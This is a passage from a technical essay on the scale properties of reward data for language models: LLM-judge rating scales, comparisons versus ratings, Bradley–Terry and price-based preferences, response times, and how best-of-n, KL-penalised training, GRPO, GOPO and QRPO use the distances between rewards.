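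A change that improves how a judge orders answers can make its scores less comparable across tasks. When the fine-tuned judge scored all the answers to a task together, with examples in the prompt, its pair accuracy rose from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation between its average score for a task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. Its scores had become close to ranks within each group, so a 7 meant that an answer was good relative to the others in its group but was little indication of whether the whole group was good. A developer who pooled such scores across tasks would repeat the mistake of pooling Ruth's and Sam's.

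### Changing the scale before the rating

Unlike recoding a finished rating, offering a different response scale can change which category the rater chooses, even when the two scales look equivalent.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. They used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three levels of detail in the prompt, for a total of 240 designs across the two tasks. They converted all the scores to the 1–7 scale and compared them with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people per sentence.

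On average the judges' ratings were close to people's, with a bias of only 0.11 points. But changing the scale alone moved one judge's average toxicity rating by 0.93 points. The main source of the problem was the scale from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Subtracting 4 from every rating on a scale from 1 to 7 produces this scale, and that is an admissible rescaling even for an interval scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read 0 as "neutral" and not as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Defining each number in the prompt reduced the problem.

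In 53% of the toxicity comparisons, changing the scale reversed whether a judge gave higher or lower ratings than people did. The ranking of judges also changed with the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three best for sentiment on the seven-point scales but eighth to tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. Many of these changes in rank involve small differences, since most judges rated sentiment well.

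The human ratings in that study were all on the 1–7 scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had people switch scales too. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The table gives the agreement between the average human score and the models' scores, where 1 is perfect. Unlike a rank correlation, this measure also falls when one side scores consistently higher:

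| Comparison with people | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models, all items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Average of six models, similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Average of six models, MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o, all items | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, all items | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B, all items | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

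GPT-4o agreed best with people on every scale, but the order of DeepSeek and Mistral changed on the 0–100 scale, where Mistral came out ahead. Li and colleagues recommend 0–5 as the best scale overall, but it wasn't the best for sentence similarity or MT-Bench. With only 25 items per benchmark, these differences are weak grounds for choosing a scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the finer scales, 0–1 and 0–100, came closer to human ratings than the seven-point ones.

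Li and colleagues also compared each model's ratings across the three scales on the full benchmarks, after converting all the ratings to a range from 0 to 1. The average agreement was 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral's was only 0.48. Some of the disagreement would probably appear even if a model used the same scale three times, because the models' outputs were partly random. Still, a linear conversion between scales is least reliable for open-ended chatbot answers, which make up most reward data.

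## Whether asking for comparisons avoids the problem

Ruth, the generous rater, and Sam, the strict one, would both choose answer P over answer Q in a side-by-side comparison. Applying an increasing function to either rater's private scores would not change that choice, because it depends only on the order of that rater's scores. A developer can therefore use a single comparison without assigning numbers to ratings or correcting for the rater's severity. Majorities of such choices can still form cycles, but if people also compare more reliably than they score, a developer has good reason to collect choices instead of ratings.

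### Whether people compare better than they score

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to 100 people each on Amazon's crowdworking site. A random group estimated a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph, and the rest said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the estimates into choices, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers:

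| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

If people compared two items by first scoring each one, comparing and scoring would have about the same error rate. The tasks most like rating a chatbot had no correct answer, so Shah and colleagues measured how often participants disagreed. Comparing had a smaller advantage on these tasks, with disagreement rates of 29% against 31% for advertising slogans and 22% against 27% for search results. A choice also carries less information than a number, so comparing gives better final estimates only if its error rate is low enough.

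Newer studies have found similar results. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when based on choices (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when based on ratings (0.697). Part of the difference may come from ties, since an expert who sorts 50 paintings into five grades must give many of them the same grade.

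In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among professional translators. When the translators marked errors in one translation at a time, their agreement on which of two translations was better was 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.235 for English to German. When they simply compared the two, agreement was 0.238 and 0.240. Comparing cost about a third less, which may matter more to a developer than the small gain in agreement.

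Comparisons can also pick up differences that a rating scale is too coarse to record. Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But people may apply a different standard when they compare. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a pair in which the annotators who ranked the responses liked one for its density and found the other dull. The ratings of the same responses did not match that ranking.

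*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models a rating as the true reward distorted by an unknown increasing function and by noise. In this model, comparisons have a better guarantee than ratings when the ratings are extremely distorted. If comparisons are as biased and noisy as ratings, they have no provable advantage, so the case for them depends on evidence about how people judge.

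### Regression and Bradley–Terry on the same answers

HelpSteer2's raters both scored and compared the same answers. That allowed Wang and colleagues to train some reward models on the ratings, by regression, and others on the comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry model:

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
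| Bradley–Terry on choices alone | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| The same, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7% |

They conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses everything the raters reported. The 0.3-point difference between the best regression model and the weighted Bradley–Terry model is well within what chance could produce on a benchmark of 2,985 items. The two kinds of data also seem to complement each other, since the combination scored highest.

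These accuracies don't show which model has the right distances between rewards. The regression model's predictions typically stay between 0 and 4, and a 3 still means "mostly helpful", but the steps between ratings are equal only because of how the ratings were coded as numbers. Bradley–Terry rewards aren't tied to a rating scale in this way. The team's best model, a Bradley–Terry model, gave the benchmark's answers rewards from −33.50 to 2.65.

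Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to convert experts' choices between paintings into scores from 1 to 5. The two sets of scores differed by 0.28 points on average. When they anchored both methods to a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, the difference fell to 0.16. The choices determined most of the order of the scores, but ratings were needed to set the scale.

### How choice frequencies become distances

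Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% preference for A over B means that A's reward is higher by about 1. That figure depends on the logistic curve as well as on the people. The Thurstone model uses a normal curve instead, and a straight line up to 100% is another possibility. The table sets the lead at 73% to 1 for each curve:

| Share choosing A | Lead, logistic curve | Lead, normal curve | Lead, straight line |
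|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

All three curves put the leads in the same order, and the logistic and normal curves nearly agree until choices become close to unanimous. Beyond that, the distances depend heavily on the curve. An improvement that 99.9% of people prefer is about seven times as large as one that 73% prefer under one curve, and about twice as large under another.

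With enough data, a developer could test the curve. If 73% of raters choose X over Y and 73% choose Y over Z, the share choosing X over Z should be 88% under the logistic curve, 89% under the normal curve and 96% under the straight line. The straight line would be easy to rule out. Distinguishing the logistic curve from the normal curve would take about 4,000 comparisons of X with Z, even if the developer knew the other two percentages exactly.

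Reward data seldom allow either test. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts these data with a public chatbot leaderboard, where people made more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. In reward modelling, each answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. A single choice gives an observed frequency of 0% or 100%, so the reward model has to estimate the real frequency from choices between other, similar answers.

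### What a 75% choice rate measures

Even with the right curve, a frequency can mean several things. Suppose 75% of choices favour A. The Bradley–Terry lead is about 1.1 in each of these cases, although asking everyone a second time would give different results:

| Source of the 75% | Raters who give the same answer twice |
|---|---|
| Every rater wavers and picks A three times in four | 62.5% |
| Three quarters always pick A and one quarter always pick B | 100% |
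| Half always pick A and the other half guess | 75% |

The percentage of raters who choose A reflects how strongly they prefer it only when raters waver because the answers are close. When the percentage reflects a stable disagreement, the reward can even favour the answer that is worth less on average. If three quarters of people prefer A by 1 point and the rest prefer B by 10, B is worth 1.75 points more on average, but the Bradley–Terry model gives A the higher reward.

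*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no learning method in a class covering most practical ones can determine from anonymous comparisons how much reward differences vary between people. This limit does not apply if the data include at least two choices from each person and record which choices came from the same person.

People often seem to change their choices when they repeat a comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare pairs of chatbot answers they had judged before. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". We would expect this difference if people waver more when their preferences are weak, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance.

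In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotations don't reflect any preference. Their evidence comes from scores rather than choices. One person in the PRISM dataset scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, people scored pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of these paired scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

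Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, but the same rate could come from someone who has no preference, or whose choice depends on wording or the order of the answers. HelpSteer2's raters, for example, preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though the second answers may have been slightly better.

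A win rate near 100% is ambiguous too. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that accurate health information would beat dangerous advice about as often as a clean answer beats one with a spelling mistake, although the difference in health advice matters far more.

### Why comparisons may not identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that this problem limits any algorithm that learns only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. No such algorithm can pick the most preferred of the available models for every possible set of preferences, however much data it gets.

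The proof needs only two prompts and two models. One prompt asks for a drug dose and the other for a birthday poem. Model M gives the correct dose and a dull poem, while model N gives the wrong dose and a lively poem. A hospital and a greeting-card company both prefer the correct dose and the lively poem, but they weigh them differently:

| | Value of the correct dose | Value of the lively poem | Better model |
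|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 1 | M |
| Greeting-card company | 1 | 10 | N |

Both organisations would make the same choices between responses. An algorithm given only those choices must return the same model to both, so the model will be wrong for one of them.

The theorem matters only when training involves trade-offs. If one available model gave both the correct dose and the lively poem, comparisons would be enough to identify it as the best. To see whether trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

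Sun and colleagues disagree and argue that a reward only needs to be correct up to an increasing transformation, because its purpose is to find good responses. That is right for a system that writes several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, but it doesn't follow for a choice between M and N, where a gain on one prompt comes with a loss on another.

The theorem also depends on what people compare. If the hospital compared M with N as whole models, its choice would answer the question directly, although Whitfill and Slocum suggest that such a judgement could take a person weeks. People could also compare gambles, such as a mediocre answer for certain against a coin flip between a good answer and a bad one. Under the standard axioms of expected utility, enough of these choices determine an interval scale, even though each one is only a comparison.

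Whitfill and Slocum prove that preferences between models that obey these axioms determine the rewards up to a separate shift for each prompt and a positive scale factor shared by all prompts. Sen's framework allows the same freedom when a rule adds up people's scores, with prompts in place of people. Choices between responses alone leave much more freedom, since a different increasing function could apply to each prompt. The theorem assumes those choices are free of error. Bradley–Terry gets its extra information from the errors, so its trade-offs are reliable only to the extent that how often people choose an answer reflects how much it matters.

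### Putting a price on an improvement

To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses. Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. The reward model then minimises the squared error

(r(better response) − r(worse response) − price)²

so an improvement priced at $5 should count five times as much as one priced at $1.

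The clearest test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, a version of DPO trained on prices favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that the prices contain information about trade-offs that choices alone do not.

The results from training a full language model on the real prices are weaker:

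| Measure | DPO on choices | DPO on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, because training on prices improved the important cases and made style worse. But the accuracies are mostly close to chance, and they varied widely with the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The share of preferred responses for the price-trained model ranged from 34% to 65% across three settings.

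Whitfill and Slocum also report that the prices are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. The evidence is indirect, because the model assumes logistic noise in judging each pair but makes no assumption about how the size of the differences varies across pairs.

One labeller's prices form an interval scale of value only if each additional dollar is worth the same to that person. Whitfill and Slocum assume this, which is reasonable for small sums. However, the labellers never paid, so their prices could behave like any other numbers on a rating form. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes such values as cognitively challenging to report and labels such as "strong" and "weak" as easier. Some of the valuations were multiples of a reference improvement rather than amounts of money. A direct test would check whether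 the price of moving from X to Y plus the price of moving from Y to Z equals the price of moving from X to Z. The three-prompt test gives some indirect support, since the sum of the prices usually predicted the labeller's overall choice.

Comparing prices between people is harder to justify. A rich labeller may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation. They defend this by noting that multiplying the reward by a constant changes nothing. But that holds when the whole reward is multiplied by the same constant, and here each labeller's prices are divided by a different number.

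Suppose Ruth prices two corrections of medical errors at $10 and $20, and Sam prices two corrections of typing errors at $1 and $2. Dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation ($5 for Ruth, $0.50 for Sam) gives 2 and 4 for both, so correcting a typing error counts as much as correcting a medical one. This could happen here because no two labellers priced the same training pairs. The labellers' agreement on a small separate set was about 67%. If they all saw similar mixes of pairs, dividing by the standard deviation would be a sensible convention, but it would still assume that everyone cares equally about the average pair.

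### Response times

People usually take longer over close decisions, so the time a choice takes may indicate how far apart the answers are. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use this to respond to Bond and Lang's objection that ordered answers don't reveal how happiness varies within a category. If a survey asks only whether people are happy or unhappy, someone far above the threshold should say "happy" quickly, and someone just above it slowly.

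The method compares two groups at every response time. If at least as many people in group A as in group B have answered "happy" by each moment, and no more have answered "unhappy", then happiness in group A stochastically dominates happiness in group B. This uses only the order of the response times, so a researcher doesn't need to know how many seconds correspond to how much happiness. The basic version requires everyone's speed to depend on distance from the threshold in the same way, though Liu and Netzer show that the method still works with some differences between people.

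An online survey of about 8,000 people tested the idea, using follow-up questions that split each answer further. For example, those who later chose "very happy" over "moderately happy" should have answered the first question faster. All 28 comparisons of this kind went in the predicted direction, and 25 were significant at the 1% level. With two categories, the response times were often enough to rank groups on satisfaction with work, but often not enough to rank them on patience.

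With three categories, the response-time method could not rank any groups. A person in the middle category who moves away from one threshold moves towards the other, so a fast answer there is ambiguous. A choice between two outputs has only one threshold, the point where both seem equally good, so it is a natural use for response times.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a psychological model of decision-making to combine choices with response times and learn rewards from fewer questions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward differences. Sorting each annotator's choices separately keeps a naturally slow annotator from seeming to have weak preferences. On simulated choices and times, the method matched Bradley–Terry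 with 61 to 83% of the data.

On MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair of chatbot answers, reward models trained with real response times performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured the link between response time and strength of preference. Sorting by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry, which was not statistically significant. Sorting by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement is a choice frequency, so the signal that helped most mixes strength of preference with disagreement between people.

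## What the training algorithm does with the distances between rewards

A training algorithm receives a reward as a number, whether it comes from ratings, choices, prices or response times. Some algorithms use only the order of these numbers, so wrong distances between them do no harm. In others, every distance affects how the model's behaviour changes.

Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of three ways, each with a probability of one third. One reward model scores the answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 1, 2.8 and 3. Both rank the answers in the same order, but the first places the middle answer halfway between the worst and the best, while the second places it close to the best.

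### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Applying an increasing function to the rewards doesn't change which answer is kept, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. With n = 2 there are nine equally likely pairs of answers. The developer keeps the lowest answer in one of them, the middle answer in three and the best in five, so the probabilities are 11%, 33% and 56% under both reward models. Rescaling with an increasing function also doesn't change which output in a fixed list has the highest score.

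Choosing the best of n answers uses only the order of their rewards, but training a model to do well at best-of-n also uses the distances, because it averages the winners' rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) studies training that maximises the expected highest reward among n answers. Suppose the lowest answer scores 1 and the best scores 3. Policy S always gives the middle answer, while policy T gives the lowest and the best equally often. With two tries, T's highest reward is 3 three times out of four and 1 otherwise, an average of 2.5. T therefore beats S if the middle answer scores 2, but not if it scores 2.8.

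### Averages over outcomes and sums over steps

Most reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so it averages over outcomes much as HelpSteer2 averaged over raters. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst answer 40% of the time has an expected reward of 2.2 under both reward models. A policy that always gives the middle answer gets 2 under the first model and 2.8 under the second, so it is the worse policy under the first and the better one under the second. As with average ratings, the order of two policies is sure to survive an order-preserving rescaling only if one policy's rewards stochastically dominate the other's.

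Adding up rewards over several steps creates the same problem. A three-turn conversation with rewards of 2, 2 and 2 has a total of 6, and one with rewards of 3, 3 and 1 has a total of 7. If the middle rating is given a reward of 2.8 instead of 2, the totals are 8.4 and 7, and the first conversation has the higher total.

Even a shift can change which conversation has the higher total reward if the conversations differ in length. Two turns with a reward of 3 each add up to 6, and three turns with a reward of 1 each add up to 3. If the developer adds 4 to every reward, the totals become 14 and 15, and the longer conversation ranks higher.

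### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. If the policy can take any form, the best one has a simple formula:

probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At this optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

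odds of A against B = reference odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

So each distance between rewards becomes a multiplication of the odds. At β = 1, a lead of 1 multiplies them by 2.7 and a lead of 0.2 by 1.2. For the three answers, this gives:

| Procedure | Rewards 1, 2, 3 | Rewards 1, 2.8, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 11%, 33%, 56% | 11%, 33%, 56% |
| Penalised training, β = 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 7%, 42%, 51% |

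Adding the same number to all three rewards leaves the policy unchanged, because the odds depend only on the differences between rewards. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β and moves the policy to 2%, 12% and 87%. With only two categories, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, every recoding just shifts and stretches the rewards, which is equivalent to changing β. With three or more, a recoding that changes the relative sizes of the gaps gives a policy that no choice of β could produce from the original rewards.

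The shift can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the policy. This is convenient, because rewards learned from comparisons leave exactly that shift undetermined. A separate stretch for each prompt is not harmless, since it changes how far the policy moves from the reference on that prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues use this deliberately. They prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, training for at least one success in k tries is equivalent to ordinary training with β replaced by

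β / (k(1 − p)^(k − 1))

where p is the trained policy's chance of success on the prompt. With k = 2, a prompt with a 90% success rate gets a penalty five times as heavy, and one with a 10% success rate gets a penalty a little over half as heavy. Training effort therefore moves towards the harder prompt.

When β is very small, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the top-scored answer, and most recodings barely change it. HelpSteer2's β of 0.003 is small enough that a lead of 0.01 in its standardised goodness score would multiply the higher-scored answer's odds by about 28. But Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that training has trouble reaching the optimum, so two rewards with almost the same optimal policy can still produce different models.

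### Which rewards are interchangeable

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) covers these cases in a general framework. Data are sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result. This test resembles the definition of a meaningful statement.

They apply it to Markov decision processes, in which an agent takes an action in each state, chance may help determine the next state, and later rewards count for less by a discount factor γ. Leaving aside steps that can never occur, their main results include these:

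| What someone computes or observes | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any that keep the same best actions in every state |
| A softmax policy, which tries every action but favours the better ones | Potential shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward |
| Error-free choices between sequences of steps | At most, increasing functions that keep zero at zero |
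| Error-free choices between gambles over whole sequences | A positive stretch, and potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. In a conversation that ends after one answer, Φ is 0 at the end, so shaping subtracts Φ(prompt) from the reward of every answer. Penalised training also allows this separate shift for each prompt. Zero has to stay at zero in the third row because the sequences can differ in length, as the two conversations did.

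Error-free choices reveal only the order of the rewards, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that order is not enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are uncertain. In the three-answer example, choices between the answers fit both reward models, but taking the middle answer for certain is better than a 60% chance of the best under only one of them. Most of the other data sources they study are sufficient, including choices with the errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. That result requires unlimited data and raters who make exactly those errors.

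Two rewards can also be interchangeable in one environment and not in another. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 1 for either outcome. If the action later succeeds 90% of the time, the averages are 1.8 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different consequences.

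### Ordinal decision processes

Researchers have also tried changing what the agent maximises so that order is enough. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019), the agent receives an ordered tier instead of a number, an idea that Weng had formalised in 2011. The algorithm estimates how often each tier follows an action, immediately and later on. It then values the action by its chance of leading to a better tier than a randomly chosen alternative. For actions a and b, that chance is the sum over all tiers of

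share of a's outcomes in the tier × (share of b's outcomes below it + half of b's share in it)

If one action leads to the best of three tiers 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time, and another always leads to the middle tier, the first has a 0.6 probability of producing the better outcome. Recoding the tiers doesn't change this probability as long as it preserves their order.

Zap and colleagues motivate the method with medicine, where numerical rewards can let several cured patients make up for one death. But their value function has a similar fault, because a treatment that cures 99% of patients and kills 1% has a 0.99 probability of beating one that always brings partial recovery, however much worse death is than the other outcomes. They mention that a policy could avoid a tier completely, but this would require a separate rule. The value also depends on which other actions are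 available, as with the Borda count.

Zap and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, ordinal Q-learning reached the maximum score of 200 sooner than the standard numerical version. On Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed arm, the standard version learned faster but ended at a similar level. When they changed the numerical rewards but kept their order, the standard version often did much worse. With neural networks and 1,000 episodes of Acrobot, it succeeded about 60% of the time, while the ordinal version succeeded nearly every time.

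That experiment subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided the results by 100, which left the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged. The subtraction could matter because episodes differ in length, and the division could matter because a neural network may learn poorly from very small rewards. The result is evidence that numerical methods are sensitive to the origin and unit of the reward, but the experiment didn't test recodings that change the relative sizes of the gaps.

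### Standardised rewards in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers introduced in 2024 with a model called DeepSeekMath, is now widely used for training language models. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero.

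Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, prove that shifting the rewards and stretching them by a positive factor leaves the advantages unchanged, just as it leaves HelpSteer2's standardised goodness score unchanged. GRPO standardises the rewards for each prompt separately, so the shift and the stretch can differ between prompts. In effect, it treats each prompt's rewards as a separate interval scale. Rewards of 2.99, 3 and 3.01 therefore have the same influence as rewards of 1, 2 and 3, even if the answers in the first set are practically equivalent.

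GRPO still uses the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards within a group. If each of the three answers appears once, the first reward model gives them advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the second gives −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82. The middle answer contributes nothing to the update under the first reward model, but under the second, GRPO reinforces it about 70% as strongly as the best answer.

### Ranks in place of rewards

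Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that reward models learn mainly from comparisons, so their order is more trustworthy than their distances. They keep the rest of GRPO but replace the advantage with

advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

where G is the number of answers in the group and the best answer has rank 1. The three answers get −2, 0 and 2 from either reward model. With eight answers, the advantages run from 2 to −2 in steps of 0.57.

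The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to summarise text, chat and follow instructions. After equal numbers of training steps, GPT-5 usually chose the answers of the model trained on ranks over those of the GRPO model. At the largest size, the win rate of the model trained on ranks ranged from 52% to 61% for summaries and from 46% to 59% for chat. The models trained on ranks also reached the GRPO models' best average reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps.

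Some of this speed may come from larger updates rather than from discarding distances. For a group of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 with ranks and 1 with GRPO. Choi and colleagues show that the larger updates move the policy away from the reference faster. Comparing the methods after the same number of steps therefore partly compares policies that have moved different distances from the reference. Rescaling the rank advantages so that their average square is 1 would separate the two effects.

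Recoding the rewards doesn't affect GOPO because it always puts equal distances between ranks, but equal spacing is still a choice of distances. If a developer replaced the rewards in a group with 1, 2, 3 and so on, from lowest to highest, ordinary GRPO would produce the same advantages as GOPO, up to a constant factor. Advantages of −3, 1 and 2 would preserve the order just as well as −2, 0 and 2, but would push the middle answer up.

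These distances come from the other answers in the group. GOPO's formula is equivalent to

advantage = 4 × (number of answers beaten) / (G − 1) − 2

Averaged over many groups, an answer's advantage therefore depends on the share of the current policy's answers that it beats. As the policy improves, the same answer beats a smaller share of them, so its advantage falls.

### Quantiles of the reference policy

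In Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre replace an answer's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. An answer that scores at least as high as 70% of them gets 0.7. Applying any increasing function to the rewards leaves the quantiles unchanged, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt.

Their main purpose was to calculate Z. For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible answer, and estimating it from samples can be hopeless. They calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles remove the difficulty because, for continuous rewards, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z is then the average of exp(t/β) over that range:

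Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

With Z known, a single scored answer is enough to train on, whereas DPO needs a pair. The training loss is

(quantile − β log Z − β log(policy probability / reference probability))²

Quantiles depend on how often the reference policy gives each answer. The three answers would get these values under different reference policies:

| Reference probabilities, lowest to best | Quantile rewards |
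|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.1, 0.9, 1 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.8, 0.9, 1 |

The step from the lowest answer to the middle one is eight times the step from the middle to the best under the second reference policy, and the two steps are equal under the third. The raters' opinions and the reward model's scores are the same in both cases. A quantile can be read clearly as a win rate against the reference policy, but a developer would need another argument to treat it as a measure of quality.

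The developer can also apply an increasing function to the quantile, such as the logarithm. Since exp(log(quantile)/β) is the quantile raised to the power 1/β, the logarithm gives the policy that best-of-n sampling would produce with n = 1/β + 1. In the three-answer example, counting ties as half gives quantiles of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. At β = 1, the logarithm gives probabilities of 11%, 33% and 56%, exactly as in best-of-2, while the quantiles themselves give 23%, 32% and 45%. The two policies differ, although neither changes under any recoding of the original rewards. In preliminary tests, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre found that the logarithm worked slightly worse.

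They compared QRPO with DPO, which they trained on choices, and with REBEL, which fits the reward difference between two answers. Each method had the same budget of 225 training runs. The table gives the best models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, adjusted for answer length:

| Starting model and training data | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
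| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO scored 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. So discarding the original distances did not hurt performance in these experiments. However, the chat experiments estimated the quantiles very roughly, using one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air, which makes every quantile either 0 or 1, and three on UltraFeedback. The results are therefore weak evidence that quantiles have the right spacing. QRPO also learns from single answers while REBEL learns from pairs, so the choice of distances may not explain the whole difference between their scores.

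### The case for keeping margins

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a reward should preserve the distances between answers as well as their order. Suppose every answer has a true quality q, and the ideal training would maximise its average. If the reward is q multiplied by a positive constant, plus any constant, GRPO makes the same updates as it would with q. If the reward keeps the order but changes the relative distances, GRPO pushes some answers too strongly and others too weakly. The argument is valid, but it assumes that quality has an interval scale, and it doesn't provide a way to find the distances.

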